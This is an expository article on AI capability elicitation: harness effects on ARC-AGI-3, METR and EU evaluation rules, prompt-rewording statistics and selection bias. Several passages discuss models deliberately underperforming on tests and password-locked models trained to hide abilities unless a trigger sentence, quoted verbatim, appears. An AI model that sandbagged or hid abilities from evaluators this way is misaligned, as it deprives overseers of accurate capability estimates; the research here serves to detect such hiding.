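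The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra without reasoning in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also objects to the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol had used the Standard harness. In a statement OpenAI published with the launch, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize instead credited the model with a "meaningful step change".

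Comparing both models under both conditions supports part of each view. The harness mattered greatly, but only with a model that could use it. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7, a gain that can't come from the harness. Yet much the same memory features that raised Astra's score to 99.9 percent raised Sol's only to 38.3. Sol's figure is for the public games and Astra's is for a semi-private set, so the comparison is rough.

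Changing the harness is not a meaning-preserving change, because it alters the information the model receives on each move. But the added information is only what the model has already seen, done and thought in the same game, and nobody told it the rules. The 99.9 percent score is therefore good evidence that Astra can work out these games when it keeps its memory, and the 62.7 percent score would have been a poor basis for denying that. The lower score is still useful as a measure of how well the model chooses what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should also be able to solve the games under the conditions that produced the lower score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two kinds of result.

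### What evaluators now require

The METR guidelines turn the one-sided inference into a procedure. An evaluator first gives the model suitable tools, room to reason and basic training in following instructions, then sorts the remaining failures into three types. A spurious failure, such as a refusal, a truncated prompt or an answer that breaks a simple formatting rule, has an easy fix that works on almost any task. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff failure has an easy fix for one kind of task that causes trouble on others, like the prompt that made GPT-3 answer "I don't know" to easy questions.

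The evaluator improves the prompt and tools on a set of practice tasks. On the separate test tasks, the evaluator may correct only spurious failures and other failures they decided in advance to patch. They can either repair the fault and run the task again or count the run as a success. If a model completes 40 of 100 runs, refuses in 15 and loses 5 to crashes, counting the refusals and crashes as successes raises its score to 60. This may overestimate the model's ability, because some of those 20 runs might have failed anyway, but the guidelines accept overestimates more readily than underestimates. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment.

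European rules support the same conclusion. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to providers of the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to minimize under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. Suggested methods include prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding (software that organizes the model's work), fine-tuning and more computing time per answer. At a minimum, signatories must match the ability of relevant misusers to elicit the model's capabilities, as well as the tools and scaffolding that ordinary users are expected to have.

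Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators must have enough time, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the estimate. The European Commission also takes account of the skeptics' concern in a separate appendix, which lists a lack of reliable performance among the possible sources of risk.

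The code is voluntary, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Providers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The same institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares reports from eight developers with Appendix 3.2. One entry records flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such reports show which methods a developer used, but not how much ability remained hidden afterwards.

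The AI Security Institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and notes that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Its checklist for researchers includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, guarding against leaked data and reporting both positive and negative results.

### Whether one more prompt can always rescue the claim

If a failure never proves that an ability is absent, a believer in hidden capacity can answer every failure by proposing another prompt. Skeptics object that the claim of hidden capacity is then empty, because no result could count against it.

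The objection is right about the claim that some possible prompt would bring success, but evaluators rarely need a claim that broad. In its guidelines, METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they don't expect another team to do much better on the test tasks. METR acknowledges in a footnote that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week, but evaluators don't have to rule this out. Their declaration can still be refuted, and METR proposes inviting a second team to attempt it and later comparing the model's actual performance with the projection.

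Failures can also accumulate into evidence. Let π be the probability, before any test, that the model has the ability, and let f be the probability that a prompt fails even if it does. If a model without the ability always fails, and the prompts fail independently of one another, then after k failures:

P(ability | k failures) = π × fᵏ ÷ (π × fᵏ + 1 − π)

With π = 0.5 and f = 0.8, one failure lowers the probability only to 44 percent, but ten lower it to about 10 percent and twenty to about 1 percent. A long series of failures is therefore much stronger evidence than a single one, provided that the prompts really differ. Twenty copies of one instruction with different punctuation may all fail for the same reason, in which case they count for hardly more than one failure.

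The formula is useful only if testers have some idea of f. They can estimate it by hiding an ability on purpose and trying to recover it. METR suggests running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model, which is trained to act weaker unless the prompt contains a certain password. If evaluators can recover the full score without the password, they have some reason to believe that an ability they fail to find in another model is absent. METR's guidelines make this test optional, and an obstacle that researchers installed may be easier or harder to overcome than one that arose by accident.

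When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities in the time available. Small changes to the surrounding software had brought substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. In such cases the models' upper limit remains unknown, and a skeptic can fairly say that the evaluators haven't shown a hidden ability either.

### Whether the prompt supplies the ability

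The second objection is that although a better prompt or harness produces better results, the ability was not in the model, because a good enough prompt can supply what the model lacks.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most people in machine learning tacitly hold that a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it does the task reliably. This definition explains why a model can fail on a bad prompt and still have the ability, just as a connoisseur who can spot forged Ming vases keeps that skill in a badly lit room. But they show that the definition has a serious problem, because it also credits models with abilities they lack. If a prompt orders a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition.

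That prompt works for only one sum, so a longer test would expose it. But a more elaborate template could calculate each sum and paste the answer into the prompt. Any model that can copy would then score 100 percent on a test of any length, and by the usual definition it would be able to add. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that success not be a coincidence, meaning that the model must get the right answers by doing the task rather than something else that happens to give the same output. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model is an agent.

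On this account, a failure counts against an ability only if the model was attempting the task, and a success counts only if the model did the essential part of the work. How reliably the model must succeed depends on the purpose. For harmful abilities, Harding and Sharadin accept that success in a single situation may be enough to cause concern.

Researchers can partly measure who did the work. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on a task in three conditions:

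natural capability = P(right answer | nothing supplied)

intrinsic capability = P(right answer | correct prerequisites supplied)

resilience capability = P(right answer | false prerequisites supplied)

In the earlier example of comparing two rivers, the prerequisites are their lengths. If a model is right 60 percent of the time unaided and 95 percent of the time when the prompt states both lengths, it can compare the numbers but doesn't reliably produce them itself, so the prompt supplies part of the ability. If false lengths then reduce its accuracy to 10 percent, it is clearly relying on the numbers in the prompt. The objection is weak when changing a colon or a line break raises the score, because neither contains any prerequisites.

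This objection is also weak against "Let's think step by step", which is the same for every problem, and against examples with random labels. It is stronger against examples with correct labels, since large models can learn from them. The METR guidelines make a similar distinction between hints. The prompt may include facts that help on nearly all tasks, such as the current date or how the tools work, and a failure caused by lacking them is spurious. If the model needs a hint that helps on only one task, the failure is real.

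In Astra's case, the harness appears to have returned the model's own work to it. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so this claim rests partly on OpenAI's description. A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers, planners and search programs for each game. The human players didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

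Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the average score over many questions and prompts is well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. It calls an ability latent if it appears only after steering or a particular prompt, and absent if it requires explicit training. By these definitions, a skeptic and an evaluator could agree that a model with scores of 40 and 70 has a latent capability, though they might still expect different things of the model.

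There is likewise no natural boundary between a model and its harness. Harding and Sharadin treat the trained network as the model and everything around it as background conditions, but they regard this as a convention and would count a sufficiently complex scaffold as creating a new model. The boundary may hardly matter for assessing misuse, because an attacker can use the model and its tools together. It matters more when someone uses the score to predict how the same model will do with other software, because the part of the ability that came from the harness may be missing.

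## What the best of many prompts can and cannot show

An evaluator who tries enough prompts will usually find one that raises a model's score. The rise may come from hidden capacity, but the best of twenty scores would beat the typical one even if all twenty prompts were equally good. Before treating the best score as evidence of an ability, the evaluator has to work out how high it could be by chance alone.

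### Rewording every problem

In *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), researchers at IBM varied the test questions instead of the template around them. Their program, BenchDrift, uses one language model to rewrite each benchmark problem many times and another to discard any version that would lead a reader to a different answer. The model being tested then answers the original and the remaining versions, and a judge model marks its answers.

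Some rewrites change the style, for example by making the request more polite. Others replace names, set the problem in the world of a chef or a detective, or reorganize it as a list of variables or a series of questions. Eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered 500 problems from each of the benchmarks GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard. The models wrote out their reasoning and answered each version of a problem once, at temperature 0.

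If a model fails the original problem but solves at least one rewrite, Thakur and colleagues speak of a hidden capability. If it solves the original but fails at least one rewrite, they speak of a hidden fragility. They turn the two counts into a range around the reported score:

gained = problems failed originally but solved in at least one rewrite ÷ all problems

lost = problems solved originally but failed in at least one rewrite ÷ all problems

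best = reported score + gained

worst = reported score − lost

A problem therefore counts towards the best score if the model solves any version of it, and towards the worst score only if the model solves every version. The table gives percentages for three of the eight models. The last two columns show the gains as a share of the original failures and the losses as a share of the original successes.

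| Model | Benchmark | Worst | Reported | Best | Failures recovered | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 81 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU | 23.4 | 81.2 | 97.0 | 84 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-Hard | 16.2 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 83 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 | 85 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 16.4 | 62.2 | 92.6 | 80 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-Hard | 0.8 | 26.0 | 69.6 | 59 | 97 |
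| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 | 83 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 14.2 | 54.8 | 92.4 | 83 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-Hard | 0.0 | 9.0 | 46.6 | 41 | 100 |

Over all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the best score exceeds the worst by 74.7 points on average. By the paper's formulas, this gap should equal the share of problems on which at least one rewrite changed the result, but elsewhere the paper reports that share as 67.2 percent. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of rewrites per problem, giving an average of 20.2 in the description of the experiment and roughly 13 in the discussion of cost. This number matters because each additional rewrite can raise the best score or lower the worst, but cannot narrow the gap between them.

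### What guessing can produce

Suppose a model knows nothing about a multiple-choice question and guesses afresh each time it sees a new version. With m options and k versions, its chance of being right at least once is:

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

A program that guesses independently among four options has a 99.7 percent chance of answering at least one of 20 versions of a question correctly, and a 97.6 percent chance with 13 versions. The eight models' best scores on MMLU lie between 89.6 and 97.0 percent, so this program would beat them all. A real model may favour the same option in each version, which would lower the true chance floor. BenchDrift doesn't estimate that floor, so its high best scores on MMLU do not show hidden knowledge.

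The models weren't guessing on every question. GPT-OSS-20B got 23.4 percent of the MMLU questions right in every version, which a guesser would almost never do. The doubtful cases are the questions that a model gets right in only a few versions, since a guesser would be right in about five out of 20. Under a stricter rule that counted a question only when the model answered at least 10 of 20 versions correctly, a guesser would pass on about 1.4 percent of the questions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a similar measure, the share of tasks that a model solves with at least a chosen probability.

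Free-form mathematics is less open to this objection, because a guess rarely produces the right number. When Mistral-7B goes from 9.0 to 46.6 percent on MATH-Hard, it must be calculating many of the additional answers. But it may do so very unreliably, since a model with only a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Such successes don't show that the original wording hid an ability the model could otherwise use reliably.

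### Why strong models seem to lose more

Thakur and colleagues report that weak models gain more from rewording than they lose, while strong models lose far more than they gain. In all twelve combinations with a reported score above 60 percent, the losses were larger than the gains. They conclude that the best models' scores on a benchmark depend most on the wording.

Much of this pattern follows from the ceiling. GPT-OSS-20B starts at 94.8 percent on GSM8K, so it can gain at most 5.2 points but could lose up to 94.8. Imagine that all models were equally sensitive, and that rewording recovered 80 percent of any model's failures and broke 80 percent of its successes. With a reported score R between 0 and 1, the difference would be:

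lost − gained = 0.8 × R − 0.8 × (1 − R) = 1.6 × R − 0.8

This is a straight line that changes sign at a score of 50 percent, even though the models are equally sensitive. The formula predicts that GPT-OSS-20B would gain 4.2 points on GSM8K and lose 75.8. It gained 4.2 but lost only 56.8.

The last two columns of the table avoid the ceiling problem and reverse the conclusion. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B kept 40% of its correct answers through every rewrite, while Mistral-7B kept about 6%. On MATH-Hard, Mistral-7B kept none. GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger model, is steadier on these two benchmarks, and on MMLU the two models lose similar shares of their correct answers.

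Occasional errors unrelated to wording can also produce very low worst scores. If GPT-OSS-20B had a 5.2 percent chance of error on each version of a GSM8K problem, it would get all versions right on 47 percent of problems with 13 rewrites and on 33 percent with 20. Its actual worst score, 38.0, is between these figures.

Comparing rewrites gives better evidence that wording matters, because random errors should affect them all about equally. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9 percent of the models' correct answers wrong, whereas adding white space did so for 11.7 percent. The rewrites that did the most damage were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, although Sclar and colleagues had found only weak agreement between models on the effects of formats.

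### Rewrites that nobody checked

All this assumes that the rewrites keep the original answers. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the rewrites or the judge's marks. Their transformations include removing content and adding ambiguity, and the validator had to catch every case where this changed the answer.

The paper's opening example shows how a rewrite could make a problem unsolvable. The original problem gives the thickness of several books and asks for the total. The rewrite turns this into a chain of questions, such as how much thinner the third book is than the second, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. The rewrite as printed contains no measurements, so Phi-4's reply is correct unless they were in text that the paper replaced with an ellipsis.

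Even rare faulty rewrites would lower the worst score substantially, because a single one can turn a solved problem into a failed one. If 2 percent of rewrites were faulty, a third of all problems would have at least one faulty rewrite among their 20.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other models as generator, validator and judge. The ranking of the models by fragility hardly changed, but the average loss fell from 45.9 to as little as 34.0 points. They say this shift is within the confidence intervals of the individual results, which can't be right, because those intervals extend at most 4.4 points to either side. The average gain was steadier, falling from 28.8 to 25.9 points. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the size of the losses.

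### How the best template wins by luck

Luck also affects an evaluator who never combines answers from different prompts and simply reports the best single template. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 templates on 100 items. Each has a true accuracy of 60 percent, and their errors are independent. The typical distance of a measured score from the truth is:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

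The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 4.9 points, that is 9.2 points, so the best template will score about 69 percent and the worst about 51. An evaluator who saw only these two scores might report an 18-point swing and nine points of hidden ability, even though the templates are equally good.

The evaluator can detect this mistake by testing the winning template on 100 held-out items that played no part in the choice. If the template's true accuracy is 60 percent, its score should fall back to about 60, whereas a template with a true accuracy of 69 percent should score about 69 again. Because the second test also has a standard error of nearly five points, a single result of 65 would not distinguish between these cases, and the evaluator would need more items.

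The errors of real templates are not independent, because every template is tested on the same items. Suppose the model always gets 50 of the items right and 30 wrong, and each of the other 20 is a separate coin toss for each template. The average accuracy is still 60 percent, but the best of 20 templates now scores about 64 instead of 69. Luck can affect only the items on which the templates disagree, so an evaluator with the results for each item can estimate the size of its effect.

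Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, raised the issue early on. They noticed that researchers praised language models for learning from a handful of examples but had chosen the prompts with the help of many more. They gave nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, about a dozen candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, and only five examples with which to choose. One of their methods hid each example in turn and checked how well the model predicted it from the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. For the largest GPT-3, this method found the best prompt only 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random choice. (Perez and colleagues use "held-out" for the extra examples with which other researchers chose their prompts, not for items kept for the final test.)

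Programs now write and select the prompts, which makes the search much longer. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models revise their own instructions. In each round, a model received four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction, and the program kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed set of selection items. In some runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items to measure its true effect. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting.

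They then ran a pre-registered study, with its design and hypotheses fixed in advance. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 256 selection items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Two widely used prompt optimizers also overstated their gains when given 16 validation items, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

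Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new instruction, but none reliably improved the final result. They did remove the average bias in the reported gain by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the program never used for selection, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

The instruction with the highest score so far got that score partly by luck. If the score is inflated, a slightly better instruction may fail to beat it on the same items. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they could not isolate its effect.

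Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish two questions that a best score tends to conflate: which prompt did best on the items used in the search, and how well the result would do on new tasks if someone repeated the whole search. Their method, SIREN, addresses the second question by freezing a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splitting a fresh set of items into two parts. It uses the first part to set each prompt's weight and the second to measure performance with those weights.

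In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, however, a prompt that scores 70 percent gets only about 11 percent more weight than one that scores 60, so the estimate is close to an unweighted average over the shortlist. They point out that it may differ from the score of the single prompt that the search would select. An evaluator who wants to know how well a determined user could do with the best prompt would still have to test that prompt on held-out items.

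### Choosing a prompt for each model

The same luck can distort comparisons between models if some are tested with more settings than others. In *Construction of a Japanese Financial Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers picked the best prompt and number of few-shot examples for most models, but gave OpenAI's models one standard prompt without examples because of the cost. They argue that choosing prompts this way was fair because there were few to choose from. But even the best of five equally good settings will on average score about 1.2 standard errors too high, and OpenAI's models did not have this advantage.

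A shared prompt can also favour some models, so *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) recommends optimizing the prompt separately for each model. The researchers tested five models from 2024, whose names they had to withhold, on public benchmarks and on business tasks at the software company SAP. They compared the models' rankings before and after optimization using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses it. When they optimized only the instructions, tau averaged 0.23 over eight datasets.

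On GSM8K, tau was 0.11. Five pairs of models kept their order, four reversed it and one had been tied before optimization. Model D rose from a tie for third place to first, improving from 81.3 to 93.0 percent on 300 items that the optimizer had not used. But the original ranking had little meaning, because all five models had scored between 80.7 and 85.0 percent and the standard error was about 2 points. Some of the reordering would probably have occurred on a new set of items without optimization.

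Model D's rise may not reflect better arithmetic either. In Sadjoli and colleagues' example, its original reply gave the correct answer, 91 trees, but ended with the words "after 10 years", so the scoring program, which took the last number in the reply, recorded 10. The optimized prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, which fixed the scoring error. Faulty measurement can thus look like hidden capacity even on held-out items, because the same scoring rule produces the same error there.

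Other results in the study are weaker. One task had only 56 items, and the researchers tested on all of them, including those used for optimization. The results table repeats the GSM8K figures in three of the four MMLU columns, so the MMLU results are unusable. The researchers also ran each optimization only once, so it is unclear how much the rankings would change if they repeated it.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that the prompt optimizer GEPA raised average accuracy on chess puzzles for six of eight models, but the weakest models remained far behind. These models evidently needed more than the kinds of prompts that current optimizers find.

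### Estimating the whole range of scores

An evaluator can also report how the scores of many templates are distributed, and not just the best one. Testing every template on every item is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval, which runs each template on only a small sample of items and predicts the missing results. In its simplest form it uses the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams:

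P(right answer to item j with template i) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the quality of the template and βⱼ the difficulty of the item. The probability is 50 percent if the two are equal and 73 percent if the template's quality is one unit higher. The program fits these values to the answers collected so far. More elaborate versions also use the template's text, so that results from one template help predict the results of similar ones.

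The estimated score of a template combines real and predicted answers:

score = (right answers observed + sum of predicted probabilities for the other items) ÷ number of items

Suppose a template gets 14 out of 20 items right, and the model predicts an average success rate of 65 percent on the other 80. The template's estimated accuracy is (14 + 52) ÷ 100, or 66 percent, instead of the raw 70. If the template was lucky in its small sample, the estimate is closer than the raw score to what all the templates' results suggest.

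On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of performance over 100 templates with about as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get and the 95th as what an expert prompt writer might achieve. Few answers are enough to find the median, but the extremes are harder to estimate. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities wants to know whether any prompt succeeds, so they need the upper extreme, where the estimates are least certain.

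The 15 open models in the study typically showed a spread of about 10 points within a single MMLU subject. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the spread was much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. More recent rankings have not always been so stable. Romanou and colleagues found that padding alone could considerably reorder six open models.

PromptEval estimates performance only for prompts in the chosen set, and Maia Polo and colleagues say that choosing this set is the main remaining difficulty. The basic formula also assumes that a good template helps on every item. It can't represent a template that helps on history questions but hurts on chemistry, though such differences are important evidence about the cause of a swing.

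### Which items two templates share

The example of templates A and B, which score 40 and 70 on the same 100 items, shows how much the overlap can reveal. If success under A says nothing about success under B, the expected number of items solved under both is:

100 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 28

If the results are fully nested, meaning that B solves everything A solves, the overlap is 40.

Hidden capacity predicts full nesting if A contains an obstacle that B removes. For example, A might cut off long questions, so that the model can answer only the short ones, while B shows every question in full. An overlap of 28 would mean that items solved under A are no more likely than others to be solved under B. This is hard to explain if the model uses the same knowledge under both templates, and it would suggest that the model is guessing or relying on different cues. An overlap well below 28 would suggest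 that the templates push the model in opposite directions, for instance towards different answer options.

The difficulty of the items complicates this reading. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the model's chances of solving item j under A and B. If the two attempts at an item are independent, then over n items:

expected overlap = n × (average a × average b + covariance of a and b)

The covariance is positive when items that are easy under A tend to be easy under B too. Suppose half the items are easy, with success rates of 70 percent under A and 95 percent under B. The other half are hard, with rates of 10 percent and 45 percent. The totals are still 40 and 70, but the expected overlap is 50 × 0.70 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.10 × 0.45 = 35.5.

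An overlap of about 35 therefore does not prove that A was blocking anything. It is too large to be a chance deviation from 28, but shared item difficulty fully explains it. Some items would also be easier than others for a brittle model, or for a model whose replies under A were scored badly. Overlap can make independence or opposing biases plausible, but it can't by itself distinguish brittleness from hidden capacity. To separate the effect of the template from that of item difficulty, a researcher has to run each template several times on each item and estimate the chances a and b directly.

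### Two missing controls

Repeated runs would also provide the control that BenchDrift lacks. Thakur and colleagues compare one attempt at the original problem with many attempts at its rewrites, so the rewrites have both new wording and more chances. A fair comparison would give the original wording the same number of tries. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard formula for estimating the result. If a model solves a problem in c of n runs, its estimated chance of at least one success in k tries is:

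1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 2 successes in 40 runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 76 percent. As *GuidedSampling* (2025) notes, a model with unlimited tries will produce any answer it gives a nonzero probability, so a claim of success has to state the number of tries.

If 20 attempts at the original wording solve as many of the failed problems as one attempt at each of 20 rewrites, the rewrites helped only by providing more tries. If the rewrites solve clearly more, the wording itself must have helped. *NoveltyBench* (2025) made a similar comparison between eight replies to one prompt and replies to eight paraphrases of it, but measured the variety of the replies, not their accuracy.

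Thakur and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 to rule out random sampling as the cause of the changes. This makes the results repeatable but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 48 percent and a wrong one 49 percent. At temperature 0 it fails every time, and almost any change of wording may switch it to the right answer. BenchDrift would count this as a hidden capability, but repeated sampling at a higher temperature would show that the original wording already produced the right answer about half the time. The control therefore has to use sampling for both the original and the rewrites.

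The other missing control concerns robustness after elicitation. Suppose an evaluator has chosen template B because it beat A by 30 points on the selection items. On new items, B scores 64 and A scores 40, so the gain has shrunk to 24 points, probably because B's first result was partly luck. The evaluator then writes several rewordings of both templates and runs them on the new items. If B's rewordings average 60 and A's average 42, the remaining gain is 18 points:

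share of the gain kept = (60 − 42) ÷ 30 = 60 percent

Most of the benefit then comes from what B asks the model to do, not from its exact words. If B's rewordings averaged only 45, nearly all the benefit would depend on one particular phrasing, as the skeptic suspects. The comparison also needs rewordings of A. If they averaged 60, A's exact wording would be the exception, and the model could do the task under most ordinary prompts.

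## Whether brief training reveals an ability or teaches it

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model doesn't have to search for the right prompt, because brief training on solved examples can get the model to attempt a task properly under any template. But those examples, like a prompt, can also give the model the ability the evaluator is testing for.

The test therefore compares the improvement with what the training could have taught. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly under template A, and training on five other solved questions raises its score to 70. Five answers can hardly contain what the model needs for thirty more, so it probably had most of that knowledge already. If the training had instead used five thousand solved questions, the model might have learned the knowledge from them.

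### Abilities hidden on purpose

An evaluator who recovers some ability by training an ordinary model can't know how much is still hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which appeared before and after the problem. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to respond to this specific sentence rather than to any odd remark.

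The locked models did well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password. The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the error in a faulty program and answering MMLU questions.

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, although on MMLU the amount of spread varied by subject. A model with locks on both mathematics and programming improved at both after training on one of them, even when the two had different passwords. Programming examples can hardly teach a model to solve mathematics problems, so this spread is stronger evidence that the ability already existed than the small number of examples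 is.

Poor demonstrations were less effective. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. An evaluator who suspects that a model is better than any available expert has the same problem, because nobody can write good enough demonstrations.

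The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In one version, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model with only 1 billion parameters, because the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reinforce. A model locked into writing random tokens never produced a right answer, so it could not improve this way.

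Experiments that deliberately hide an ability probably overstate how easy recovery usually is. The researchers had specifically trained the good behaviour into the model, so it was readily accessible once anything disturbed the lock. In two of the four tasks, even training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy. An ability picked up incidentally from general training data may be much less accessible and may take more examples to bring out. The lock was also a simple rule, whereas an ordinary failure may depend on context in complicated ways. In a toy experiment, small models that had learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it through later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about a model that does badly on purpose.

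Later work on abilities that nobody had hidden found much larger differences between models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which are copies saved at different stages of its original training. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5 percent on made-up arithmetic problems. After identical reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55.

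### Counting bits instead of examples

The number of examples is a crude measure of how much a model could have learned from them. The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits. A 300-token program carries 300 bits if each token takes one bit to specify, as much as 150 such answers. This may be why one demonstration helped so much with programming and so little with MMLU.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information directly. They start from the model's loss on a label, meaning the correct answer to a training item:

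loss = −log₂(probability the model gives to the correct label)

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 50 percent, the loss is 1 bit. At 93 percent it is about 0.1 bits. During the first pass through the training data, the researchers record the loss on each label just before the model trains on it. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of labels would cost after training:

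excess description length = sum of the recorded losses − n × final test loss

Here n is the number of labels, and the final test loss is the trained model's average loss on held-out items. The sum is the number of bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to someone who has the same questions and an identical copy of the model, and who trains that copy on each label as it arrives. The excess is the part of this message that improved the model's predictions on new items.

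Take two models that train on ten labels, and suppose that both start at a loss of 1 bit and end at 0.1. The quick model drops to 0.1 right after the first label, so its recorded losses are 1 and then nine times 0.1:

quick model: 1.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 0.9 bits

The gradual model falls evenly, with recorded losses of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1:

gradual model: 5.5 − 10 × 0.1 = 4.5 bits

Both models improved by 0.9 bits per label, but the gradual model absorbed five times as much information to get there, so the quick model is the better candidate for hidden capacity. An evaluator who compared the two only before and after training would miss this difference.

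Donoway and colleagues explain the quick drop as a choice between abilities the model already has. If the prompt is "What is 2 + 2?", reasonable replies include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A single example can show which kind of reply the tester wants, and the model doesn't need to learn any arithmetic. But they go too far when they write that a label with little uncertainty can share a large amount of information with the rule behind it. Shared information is an average that can't exceed the uncertainty of either the label or the rule. A surprising yes-or-no label can give a learner more than one bit, but the average over such labels is at most one bit.

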